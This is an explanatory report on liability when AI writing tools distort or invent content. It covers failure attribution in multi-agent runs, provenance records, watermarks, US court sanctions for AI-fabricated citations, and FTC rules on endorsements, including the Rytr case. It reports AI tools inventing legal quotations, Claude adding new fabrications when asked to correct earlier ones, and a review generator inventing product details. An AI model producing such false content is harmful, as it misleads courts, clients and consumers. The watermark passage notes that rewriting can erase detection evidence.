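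An investigator also needs to know what each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records of the agents' inputs, outputs and settings. With the full record, an AI investigator found the agent responsible for the failure in 66% of cases and the step responsible in 30%. Without the inputs and details of the system's setup, these rates fell to 54% and 17%.

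The investigator in these tests also knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy in finding the exact step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. When the investigator had the answer and could also rerun parts of the task, accuracy rose to 33.3%. Halving did worst, finding the right step only 12.9% of the time, probably in part because half of an agent's log is much harder to judge than a complete version of a text.

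If one agent invents a fact and a later agent has the job of checking it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. In the skin cream example, they would blame the marketing assistant if checking the summary was part of the assistant's job, whereas under DeFA's definition the fault would lie with the earlier step where a tool first distorted the claim. Better logs alone can't settle this disagreement, because it is about cause and duty.

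Human experts often disagree as well. In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code. In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks underestimated AI investigators by accepting only one answer as correct.

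Annotators agreed much more often in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for one set of tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding tasks, which averaged 120. How much experts disagree therefore seems to depend on the task.

A rewriting chain with a source text should be among the easier cases for tracing an error, because people can compare each version with a text that doesn't change. For now, automated attribution is more useful for deciding where a person should look first than for proving who caused the error.

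### What a provenance record can show

A provenance record shows where a text came from and what was done to it at each step. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that it should include what each tool received as well as what it produced. A useful entry for the summariser in the skin cream example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source text | Link to the researchers' trial report |
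| Text received | "The cream can reduce itching in some adults." |
| Text produced | "Trial: cream stops itching." |
| Tool | Name, version and settings of the summariser |
| Instruction | "Shorten this to a headline." |
| Person responsible | Employee who ran the tool, with the date and time |
| Checks against the source | None |

The agency could see from this entry that the summary makes a stronger claim than the text the tool received, and that nobody had checked it. The record might still omit the toolmaker's standing instructions, which the company may be unable to see.

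A record is more useful if others can tell whether someone has changed it. One way to make changes detectable is to store a hash of each version, which is a short code that a program calculates from the text and that changes if even one letter does. An organisation can also add a digital signature, which lets others check who vouched for the entry.

Neither method shows that the text is true. The company could sign the false claim "Clinically proven to stop itching", and the record would still be flawless. A record can also be incomplete from the start, for example if an employee uses a chatbot on a personal phone and pastes in the result.

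The record may not travel with the text either. If the agency copies a sentence from a document into an email to the influencer, the influencer won't receive any history stored in the document's file. Organisations can reduce this problem by sending a link to the record with the text, but each of them has to keep the link intact.

A reader harmed by an error usually has no access to the record, so rules that make companies disclose evidence matter in liability cases.

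### Marks in the text itself

A watermark is a machine-readable mark that stays in the text when someone copies it. Some labelling laws call for such marks. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each point in the text, and the model slightly favours one half. A reader sees nothing unusual, but a detector with the key can count how many words come from the favoured halves.

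Let T be the number of words in a text and G the number from the favoured halves. In a text without the watermark, G should be about T/2. The detector measures how far the count is from this:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

For example, if 140 of 200 words come from the favoured halves, z is about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would reach a count that high by chance, so the count is strong evidence that the model wrote the text.

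Ordinary rewriting can weaken this evidence. Suppose another tool, without the watermark, replaces 150 of the 200 words. The 50 remaining words should contain about 35 from the favoured halves, and the 150 new ones about 75. With a total of 110, z falls to about 1.4, a level that roughly 9% of unmarked texts would reach by chance. This is too weak to show with confidence that the first model was involved. In a chain of several tools, the last one may leave the only detectable mark, even if an earlier one made the error.

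Even a clear watermark shows only that a particular model probably produced some of the words. It doesn't identify the false claim or the person who should have checked it. An accurate report may carry a watermark because someone polished it with AI, and checking for watermarks won't catch a false sentence that a person wrote.

Short texts are especially hard to trace. "Clinically proven to stop itching" has only five words, and in one out of 32 unmarked captions of that length, all five would come from the favoured halves by chance. A detector that treated this as proof would wrongly attribute those captions to the model.

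## The duty of whoever signs the document

A court can hold a lawyer responsible for a false document without finding the step that introduced the error, because the lawyer who signed it had a duty to verify it. In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited a database of 239 US cases in which lawyers submitted AI hallucinations. Some of the resulting court orders describe in detail how a text passed through several tools or people before someone filed it.

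### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a US federal court, or later argues for it, certifies a belief that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. The lawyer must have formed this belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judge Nina Wang noted in *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025) that, under an earlier decision, the signature is a promise that the lawyer has read the document and looked into the facts and the law. Section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure has a very similar test.

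A lawyer who honestly believes a false citation is accurate still breaks this rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the error. But a lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry and still gets something wrong has complied, so the duty is fault-based.

Whoever signs a document remains responsible for it when they use an AI tool. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, the California Court of Appeal compared AI with a law clerk, an intern or another lawyer who drafts a document. The signer has to check the citations in those people's drafts too.

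Courts call the signer's duty nondelegable, but it is narrower than the car owner's duty in *Maloney v. Rath*, which applied even if she was not careless herself. A lawyer who signs in blind reliance on a colleague has been personally careless, because the lawyer who signs is supposed to make the inquiry.

The duty also applies when nobody is sure which tool caused the error. In a 2025 case in Washington, D.C., a lawyer filed a brief that miscited all nine of its cases. He suspected that two editing tools, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, had inserted the errors and that Lexis+ AI had failed to catch them, according to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case*. He later suggested that an AI research tool might have mislabelled passages as quotations, or that he had added the quotation marks by mistake. Whichever explanation is right, he had not verified the citations. Judge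 Amit Mehta sanctioned him for that and called his conduct reckless, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *More Sanctions Inquiries Against Lawyers Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025).

Rule 11 covers some AI errors better than others. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer had filed a brief with invented quotations but valid legal positions. A lawyer's certification under Rule 11 concerns those positions, so the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina relied instead on its inherent authority to punish abuses of the judicial process. It held that a lawyer who leaves core research and writing to AI assumes the risk of fictitious results. This matters for rewritten texts because a tool can leave an argument intact while changing the quotations that support it.

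### A brief its lawyer never read

Sylvia Noland sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over her work as a leasing agent. She lost before trial and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, wrote the first drafts of the appeal briefs himself. He then "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, and filed them without reading them.

In September 2025, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more. Most of the cited cases existed, which made the quotations look more plausible. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on whether a party may file repeated motions for summary judgment, but the decision never mentions summary judgment.

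Mostafavi wrote and signed the briefs, and no one else handled them, so nobody had hidden anything from him. He could have compared the enhanced briefs with his own drafts and looked up the cases. Checking the briefs with other AI platforms was a poor substitute for either step, since AI checkers often miss the same errors.

He told the court that he had not known AI could invent legal sources, that the errors were isolated, and that he should be allowed to correct the briefs. The judges accepted that he had not meant to deceive them, but replied that the problem had been in the news for several years and that lawyers are expected under California's professional rules to keep up with the risks of the technology they use. They also rejected his argument that real but uncited cases supported some of his points, because finding those cases was his job.

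The court fined Mostafavi $10,000, an amount it called conservative because he had expressed remorse and had not intended the errors. The money went to the court, whose staff and judges had spent time searching for authorities that did not exist. He also had to give his client a copy of the opinion, and the court sent one to the State Bar, which disciplines lawyers.

Noland's opponents asked for their legal fees and got nothing. They had not documented their fees or alerted the court to the fabrications, which they seemed to have learned of only when the judges raised the matter. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a brief, yet these lawyers apparently answered this one without noticing that most of its quotations were invented. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in a different case, a federal judge in New York ordered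 a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI errors. Awards like this give the recipient of a text a reason to check it.

The judges decided Noland's appeal on the merits, and she lost. They could have dismissed it because of the fabrications but did not, partly because nothing suggested that she knew what her lawyer had done.

The judges published the opinion as a warning that no court filing should contain a citation the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified, whether it came from AI or any other source. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reported that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated this rule when it fined two lawyers $15,000 each.

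### An outline passed between two firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025) is closer to a commercial rewriting chain, because the AI-generated material passed from one organisation to another. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in her suit against the insurer State Farm. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to resolve a dispute over which internal documents State Farm could withhold.

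A partner at Ellis George, who was preparing for another trial, used Google Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research tool to research an outline for a brief. He emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked where the citations came from.

An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a draft. He verified the cases he had found himself but assumed that someone had already checked those in the outline. A K&L Gates partner gave general comments and assumed that the citations would be checked before filing. Ellis George then finalised and filed the brief, and the partner there assumed that a thorough check had taken place.

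K&L Gates's policy blocked lawyers without specific training from accessing legal AI tools, and neither of the firm's two lawyers involved had access. But the policy could not stop a trusted colleague from emailing them AI-generated citations.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner noticed problems with two citations and asked the lawyers to check them. They filed a revised brief the same day without those two errors, but about half a dozen others remained. The accompanying email called the two errors inadvertent and did not mention AI.

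Wilner considered this partial correction perhaps the worst part of the episode. The lawyers had fixed the two errors he pointed out without finding out where the errors came from. If the lawyers had traced both to the outline, they would have had good reason to recheck the rest of it.

Wilner rejected the briefs and denied Lacey the documents she had asked for. He ordered the two firms to pay $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs, or $31,100 in total. He made the firms jointly and severally liable, so he did not have to divide the fault between them. He did not penalize any individual lawyer, citing their candid admissions and apologies and calling the episode a "collective debacle".

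Wilner admitted that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked up the cases. He had nearly relied on them in an order. If he had, he would have unknowingly given an invented case the authority of a court.

### Telling the next person about AI

Wilner criticised the Ellis George partner for sending out the outline without disclosing that AI had produced some of the research. He wrote that this "realistically put those professionals in harm's way". Other courts don't have to follow a special master's order, and Straight Arrow News lists mandatory disclosure of AI use among the questions that remain open. But his reasoning applies to any chain. Recipients often decide how carefully to check a text based on who sent it, and a reputable sender is weaker evidence of accuracy if a chatbot supplied the facts.

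The partner's silence did not excuse the recipients. Wilner called their failure to check "deeply troubling". Other judges have been more forgiving of people who did not know about the AI use. In the Washington case, the brief's author was travelling, so a co-counsel filed it for him. The court did not sanction his co-counsel, who said they were unaware of the problem, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

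Disclosure doesn't remove the signer's duty. In *Disruptive Resources v. Ballistic Barrier Products* (2026), Judge Choe-Groves ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not sanction him, even though he had told the court himself that his use of AI had caused errors in a joint brief. Telling a colleague about an error before filing is also more useful than telling the court afterwards, because the colleague can still remove it.

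### Checks that missed the filed version

Checking one version of a document does not catch errors introduced in later versions. *Coomer v. Lindell* was a defamation case against Michael Lindell and two companies, including MyPillow. The lead defence lawyer, Christopher Kachouroff, told Judge Nina Wang that he had outlined and drafted a document himself and that "then we ran it through AI". The filed version contained nearly thirty defective citations, some to cases that did not exist. Kachouroff had left the citation check to his co-counsel, Jennifer DeMaster, and both had signed the document.

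The lawyers said they had filed an earlier draft by mistake. Wang compared the drafts, emails and file names, and did not believe this explanation. The version Kachouroff said he had reviewed was almost identical to the filed one and contained the same invented cases. The version the lawyers called correct still had errors. They had also generated their citation report from a different version, so it could not show that they had checked the draft they said they meant to file. Ordinary emails and files gave Wang much of the information a provenance record would have provided.

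She fined Kachouroff, who had delegated the check, and his firm $3,000, jointly and severally. She fined DeMaster, who had accepted the task, another $3,000. She wrote that blindly relying on another lawyer can be an improper delegation of the signer's own responsibility.

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers* (2026), one of the plaintiff's lawyers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a brief. Before it was filed, a law clerk discovered that it contained made-up quotations. The lawyer pointed out the errors to Claude and told it to correct them, but the new version contained more fabrications, and he filed it without review. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. fined him $1,000, according to the order quoted in Reason's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*.

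Edwards praised the lawyer's honesty but found his reliance on Claude hard to understand, because he already knew it had invented quotations in the same brief. The law clerk had done the difficult part by finding the errors. Someone could then have deleted the false quotations or replaced them with real ones from the cited decisions. Asking Claude to fix them instead led to another rewrite, which the clerk's check did not cover. As with the false diagnosis in London, nobody looked at the final text.

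The lawyer promised that in future a person with a law degree would check every citation and quotation just before filing. This check works only if nobody runs the brief through another tool afterwards.

### When the client uses AI

Clients usually receive a finished document that they had no part in writing, but in *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, the client himself used AI. He submitted a 40-page declaration containing what looked like exact quotations from the other side's witnesses, with page and line numbers. The defence lawyers searched the transcripts and could not find the quotations.

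The client eventually admitted that he had used AI to summarise the witnesses' testimony. His lawyer said the client had drafted much of the declaration, but conceded that he himself, as the lawyer, had a responsibility to review it. Neither had compared the summaries with the transcripts. The lawyer had questioned the witnesses himself and had copies of their testimony, so he was unusually well placed to notice the problem.

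Reason's *Client and Lawyer Both Responsible for Attorney Fees in AI Hallucination Case* names Judge Carlton Reeves as the author of the December 2025 decision, which sanctioned both the client who introduced the errors and the lawyer who let them through. According to Exterro's *Hallucinating the Facts*, the lawyer had to pay $4,000 to opposing counsel and take a three-hour course on AI hallucinations, while the client had to pay $1,000.

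This case also extends the problem from law to facts. An invented remark by a witness is harder to check than an invented court decision, because a judge can look up decisions in a public database, but checking the remark requires the transcript, which fewer people have.

Clients who take part in the misconduct can lose their claims as well as money. In an Oregon case, the judge permanently dismissed the plaintiff's claims after evidence suggested that she had participated, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Wang did not penalise the clients in *Coomer*, because their lawyer had never told them that he used AI tools.

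### How courts divide the responsibility

The table compares the penalties for the person who used AI, the others who signed or passed on the text, and the client. It includes a Kansas patent case, reported by Straight Arrow News, in which one lawyer used ChatGPT and three others signed the resulting documents without checking them.

| Case | Person who used AI | Others who signed or passed it on | Client |
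|---|---|---|---|
| *Noland* | Lawyer: $10,000 | Nobody else involved | No penalty |
| *Lacey* | No individual penalty, but his firm owes $31,100 jointly | No individual penalties, but their firm owes the same $31,100 jointly | Lost the motion, paid nothing |
| *Coomer* | Lawyer and his firm: $3,000 | Co-counsel: $3,000 | No penalty |
| *Brooks* | Lawyer: $1,000 | None reported | None reported |
| *Pauliah* | Client: $1,000 | Lawyer: $4,000 | Was the person who used AI |
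| Kansas patent case | Lawyer: $5,000 | Three lawyers: $7,000 in total | None reported |

*4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (Law360, 2026) reports that the lawyer who used ChatGPT in the Kansas case also lost his admission to the court, and that two of the others had to pay $3,000 each. The fourth had to pay $1,000. The judge treated the lawyer who used ChatGPT most severely, but treated those who had only signed almost as severely.

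Another judge, Sharion Aycock, made less of a distinction, removing all four lawyers from a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi. Two had used AI and two had signed filings without checking the sources, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026). Lawyers on both sides had relied on a tool or a colleague, so neither side could claim to have been careful.

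Signing does not always lead to a penalty. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, a lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to court filings. Five lawyers signed the motion at issue, but Judge Anna Manasco found only three of them responsible, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. She also spared their firm, which she said had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct.

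That is the opposite of *Lacey*, where only the firms paid. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, but judges can also use other powers that have different requirements. Penalising the firm encourages it to organise proper checks, while penalties for individuals discourage them from assuming that the firm has done so.

Sanction amounts are an imperfect measure of each person's blame for the original error, because judges also consider what a lawyer did after someone found it. The lawyer in *Brooks* was candid and paid $1,000. In the Oregon case, where the judge saw a "total lack of remorse" in the lead lawyer, two lawyers faced $110,000 in fines and fees, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

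### Are toolmakers getting off too lightly?

One objection is that the signer's duty punishes the last person in the chain and spares the company whose product invented the citation. Rule 11 allows sanctions against lawyers, law firms and parties to the case, and the toolmaker is normally none of these. In a Pennsylvania case from January 2026, eight fake citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", a description quoted in Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). A lawyer who pays for a legal research product may reasonably expect it to find real cases. Its maker could also fix a fault for all its customers at once, whereas a sanction directly affects only the lawyers in one case.

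Courts often look beyond the person who filed the document, so part of the objection is mistaken. In *Lacey*, the firm of the partner who wrote the initial outline paid. In the Pennsylvania case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) noted that two lawyers had signed the motion and the local one had filed it with his own credentials, but it fined the other lawyer $4,000. The local lawyer had to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Judges trace the error back through the people involved, but they don't hold the tool responsible.

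The best reply to the rest of the objection is that the signer can look up the cited case. A citation gives the case's name and where to find it, so a lawyer can usually check within minutes whether it exists, as Wilner did. But the toolmaker doesn't see the finished brief and can't know what another tool or a colleague changed later.

This justifies giving the signer a duty, but it doesn't show that the toolmaker should have none. Court sanctions are mainly meant to deter misconduct in litigation, and these decisions leave open whether a lawyer could recover the money from a toolmaker under contract or other law. It is also unclear how well sanctions deter. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit saw no sign that the problem was easing, although wider AI use and better detection could also explain a growing number of cases.

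A lawyer who opens a cited case can quickly tell if it was invented, but may have to read much of a real decision to discover that an AI summary turned a tentative remark into a firm rule. A program that only confirms that each case exists would miss this error, which is the legal version of certainty distortion.

The reply also depends on the signer having access to the source. The influencer in the skin cream example does not have the trial report, so imposing a lawyer's duty on her would not help her find the error. She could still ask for the report and refuse to post without it. The company is much more like the lawyer, because it has the report, chose the tools and can stop the advertisement.

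### Signatures in other professions

Judges also sign documents that other people rely on, but Rule 11 covers only papers presented to a court, not the court's own decisions. Straight Arrow News reported that two federal judges issued rulings with serious errors in 2025 after failing to verify AI output. A false statement in a ruling could do more harm than one in a brief, because people have more reason to trust a ruling.

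Journalism and medicine often put a similar duty on the person closest to publication, as The New York Times did in the case of the false Poilievre quotation and the NHS did in the case of the false diagnosis. But these duties came from the organisations' own rules and expectations, and the courts did not enforce them.

Engineers in the United States can divide the duty more formally. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics, engineers may not sign plans that they did not prepare or direct. One engineer may still sign for a whole project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part have signed and sealed it. The signer of a bridge design therefore does not have to repeat all the electrical engineer's calculations.

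US securities law goes further in letting people rely on others. Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, and the directors and executives who sign it can be liable for false statements. To avoid liability, they normally have to show that they investigated. For a part that rests on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, they only have to show that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. The company itself cannot use these defences.

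These professions allow a signer to rely on someone else when that person is competent, has vouched for a specific part and can be held liable for it. The outline in *Lacey* formally met none of these conditions, because nobody had certified its citations. A lawyer could ask a colleague to certify them, although under the rule in *Noland* the signer would still have to read the cases. ChatGPT can't certify citations, and its maker does not vouch for the quotations in a particular brief.

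## Advertisers, endorsers, agencies and toolmakers under United States advertising law

US advertising law can hold several parties responsible for the same false claim, even though nobody certifies an advertisement the way a lawyer certifies a brief. The company that sells the product has the strictest duty. Endorsers and agencies are responsible mainly when they knew or should have known the claim was false. Toolmakers face the least legal risk, particularly since the government dropped a prominent case against one in 2025.

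### The Endorsement Guides

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was misled, as Ferguson explained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

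The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how it applies section 5 when an advertisement relies on another person's opinion, findings or experience. *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the full text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, describes them as "administrative interpretations" and a basis for voluntary compliance. The Guides are not binding rules, so to win a case the FTC must prove a violation of section 5 itself, not just that an advertiser ignored them.

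An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser. An actor who calls an exercise machine the most effective he has ever tried is endorsing it, even if the manufacturer wrote his script. Describing only the machine's design and price would not be an endorsement.

The influencer's caption in the skin cream example could be an endorsement or ordinary advertising. "Clinically proven to stop itching" describes the cream rather than her experience of it, but it appears on her own account, where followers may read it as her recommendation. If it isn't an endorsement, the company is still responsible for it as ordinary advertising.

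### The evidence behind a claim

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before it makes a factual claim. For health claims, this means competent and reliable scientific evidence. A company that has a customer make a claim needs the same evidence as if it had made the claim itself, and customer testimonials don't count as scientific evidence.

The skin cream company has a trial report that may well support "may reduce itching in some adults". The report does not support "stops itching", let alone "clinically proven". The tools strengthened the claim with no new evidence. A company can therefore start with a substantiated claim and publish an unsubstantiated one without anyone deciding to exaggerate.

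Dropping "some adults" causes a separate problem, because consumers usually expect much the same result as an endorser who describes a product's main benefit. In one of the Guides' examples, three customers report saving $100, $125 and $150 a month with a heat pump, but fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. Adding "results not typical" does not fix the advertisement. The FTC tested similar disclaimers in another context and found that people still took the results as representative. The advertiser should state what buyers generally save, and must have evidence for that figure too.

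### When rewording becomes distortion

Advertisers may paraphrase an endorsement, but section 255.1(b) of the eCFR's *General considerations* bars them from taking it out of context or rewording it so that it distorts the endorser's opinion or experience "in any way". If the advertisement puts the endorsement in quotation marks, it must use the endorser's exact words.

A film critic's review in a newspaper is not an endorsement, but it becomes one when the film's producer uses an excerpt in an advertisement. The advertisement is deceptive if the excerpt does not fairly reflect the review.

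The Guides make no exception for an advertiser whose software did the rewording. Suppose a customer writes, "It seemed to calm my itching a little," and an AI tool changes this to "It calmed my itching." The new sentence leaves out the customer's doubt and how small the benefit was. If the company also puts it in quotation marks, it attributes to the customer words they never wrote, which would be a problem even if the paraphrase were faithful.

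Distortions like this are hard to avoid at scale because models often change a claim's certainty even when told to preserve it, as Belem and colleagues found. A company that runs hundreds of customer comments through an AI tool should expect some to come back with stronger claims. Many changes would be small, though, and the FTC would have trouble proving deception from a change too slight to matter to a buyer.

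Shortening an advertisement can make it misleading even when every remaining word is true. In another of the Guides' examples, someone went from 250 pounds to 140 in six months by drinking two weight-loss shakes a day, eating only raw vegetables and exercising vigorously for six hours daily. An advertisement that includes all of this is unlikely to make ordinary buyers expect the same result. One that just credits the shakes "together with diet and exercise" leaves out what made the case exceptional. A summariser could easily make that cut, since "diet and exercise" is a reasonable summary of that regimen.

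The rewording rule could also protect the researchers who tested the skin cream. If the advertisement named them and presented "stops itching" as their finding, it would distort their results. "Clinically tested" doesn't name anyone, so the lack of substantiation is the more direct objection.

An advertiser that uses an expert or celebrity endorser must also have good reason to believe that the endorser still holds the views presented. One practical way to meet both requirements is to send the endorser the final wording before publication. The endorser knows what they meant and can spot a distortion without a record of the intermediate rewrites.

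### How the Guides divide liability

Advertisers are liable for misleading or unsubstantiated statements made through endorsements, and can be liable even when the endorser is not. The Guides do not make the advertiser's liability depend on what it knew. They advise advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor what they publish and correct any violations. Doing so in good faith lowers the risk of FTC action but is not a complete defence.

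Endorsers may be liable for statements that they know or should know are deceptive. In one example, a celebrity watches a roaster fail five times in a row to cook a chicken in twenty minutes, then promises perfect chicken in that time. The celebrity is liable despite following a script, because they saw that the claim was false.

An endorser who isn't an expert may also be liable for claims about how well a product works, such as when a claim contradicts their own experience, or when it goes beyond that experience and the advertiser neither made nor approved it.

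The Guides illustrate this with a case similar to the skin cream example. A company asks an influencer to try a body lotion and post a video. It gives her no material about skin conditions, and she doesn't ask for any. She believes the lotion cleared up her eczema and tells her followers that it "cures eczema". She is liable because she made a claim that went beyond her own experience without a reasonable basis. The company is also liable if it lacks evidence for the claim, even though it never asked her to make it.

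Advertising agencies, public relations firms and similar intermediaries may be liable for creating or disseminating deceptive endorsements, but only if they know or should know that the endorsements are deceptive. This applies even to an agency that merely forwards a claim.

### How a withheld study changes who is liable

Unlike other endorsers, experts must examine the product as thoroughly as someone with their claimed expertise normally would. The Guides' two dermatologist examples show that much depends on what the expert could see.

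In the first, a pharmaceutical company pays a dermatologist to post about its acne treatment, and the dermatologist calls it "clinically proven". The company had given the dermatologist a write-up showing that the study was too flawed to support any conclusion. A dermatologist should have recognised the flaws, so both are liable.

In the second, the dermatologist asks for the evidence and receives a study with no apparent flaws. The company has withheld a larger, better controlled study that found no statistically significant improvement. The claim is just as deceptive, but only the company is liable, because the dermatologist had no reason to know.

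The dermatologist in the second example asked for the evidence and examined what arrived. An expert who endorsed the skin cream after reading only "Trial: cream stops itching" would have a much weaker defence. A dermatologist would not normally treat a one-line summary as enough evidence, and the expert could have asked for the report it summarised.

### The Guides applied to the skin cream

| Participant | Test | Likely result |
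|---|---|---|
| Company | Was the claim misleading or unsubstantiated? | Liable, because the trial does not support the caption |
| Agency | Did it know, or should it have known, that the claim was deceptive? | Possibly liable, because it spread an absolute health claim without asking for the trial report |
| Influencer | Did she know, should she have known, or did she add an unsupported claim of her own? | Depends largely on whether the company approved "proven" |
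| Researchers | Did they make or spread the claim? | Not liable for wording they did not write |

The influencer's caption tool changed "tested" to "proven", which may have made her legal position worse. If she had posted the agency's text unchanged, she would have been repeating claims made for the advertiser, and her liability would have depended mainly on whether she should have known they were false. Unless the company approved the new caption, she published a performance claim that came from neither the advertiser nor her own experience.

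The agency's position is harder to predict because none of the Guides' examples involves an agency that relied on a client's summary. The agency could argue that clients know their own products. But few medical treatments stop a symptom in everyone, so the agency should have questioned an unqualified promise backed by a four-word summary.

The company's liability does not depend on whether the marketing assistant read the summary, so the company cannot rely on the agency's argument or the influencer's. The strictest duty therefore falls on the company, which holds the trial report.

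### The FTC's case against Rytr

The Guides contain no separate test for the maker of a writing tool. In September 2024, the FTC tried to hold one such company, Rytr, liable under section 5 itself. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and product descriptions. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", let users choose a tone, enter a few keywords and receive up to three versions of a review.

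According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the tool invented details unrelated to the user's input. When one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review in which a delighted owner said their dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The FTC argued that reviews like this would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them.

Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The FTC concluded that the feature had little or no legitimate use.

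The FTC accused Rytr of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, or giving others what they need to mislead consumers. It also accused Rytr of an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

Rytr settled, agreeing to an order that was to bar it for 20 years from offering any service dedicated to, or advertised for, generating reviews or testimonials. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) summarises the order, which the commission approved in December 2024 over the dissents of commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

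### Why the FTC set the order aside

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. The FTC cancelled the order with Rytr's consent on December 22, 2025 (Advertising Law Updates, *No More Rytr's Block*, 2025). The White House's AI Action Plan had called for a review of past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC also concluded that the 2024 complaint had never described a violation of section 5.

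Liability for supplying the means of deception goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company had falsely labelled its products as wool and argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought them knew the labels were false. The court still held the company responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the FTC have accepted this kind of liability and explains why none of them applied to Rytr. The examples in the table come from Ferguson's dissent.

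| Situation | Earlier example | Why it did not fit Rytr, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | A manufacturer gave shops a deceptive list price, which they repeated to customers | The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material |
| The product is inherently deceptive | Companies made punch boards for illegal lottery promotions | People could use the tool to draft honest reviews |
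| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law | A clockmaker let a licensee keep using its trademark to mislead buyers | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, of illegal use |

The unfairness charge failed for a similar reason. The FTC had not identified any published review from the tool, so it had no example of harm to consumers. It had also dismissed the benefit of helping people write honest reviews.

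### How strong are the two sides' arguments?

Supporters of the 2024 case stressed how hard fake reviews are to detect. Consumers who can't tell them from real ones may waste money, while honest businesses lose sales. The consumer group Truth in Advertising argued in its *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) that fake reviews, including those written by AI, had made markets less efficient. Acting against one tool could stop many fake reviews before anyone published them.

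Ferguson replied that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, word processors and billboards, which people can also use to deceive. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, whose maker the Supreme Court had refused to hold liable for copyright infringement because people could also use the recorder lawfully. He also thought the case threatened free speech.

Holyoak pointed out that a draft can be useful even when it is wrong. Someone who reads in a draft that a dog shampoo reduced shedding might remember that their own dog now sheds more and say so in the review. She also asked why Rytr would offer several versions to compare if it expected users to post them blindly.

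The comparison with pencils is the weakest of these arguments because Rytr's tool added false details to reviews, such as a shinier coat, which a pencil can't do. The 2025 order avoids this difficulty by stating that the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material. But the complaint did allege that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content". The two statements are compatible only if a draft becomes marketing material when a customer uses it, which would make the customer responsible for the false details.

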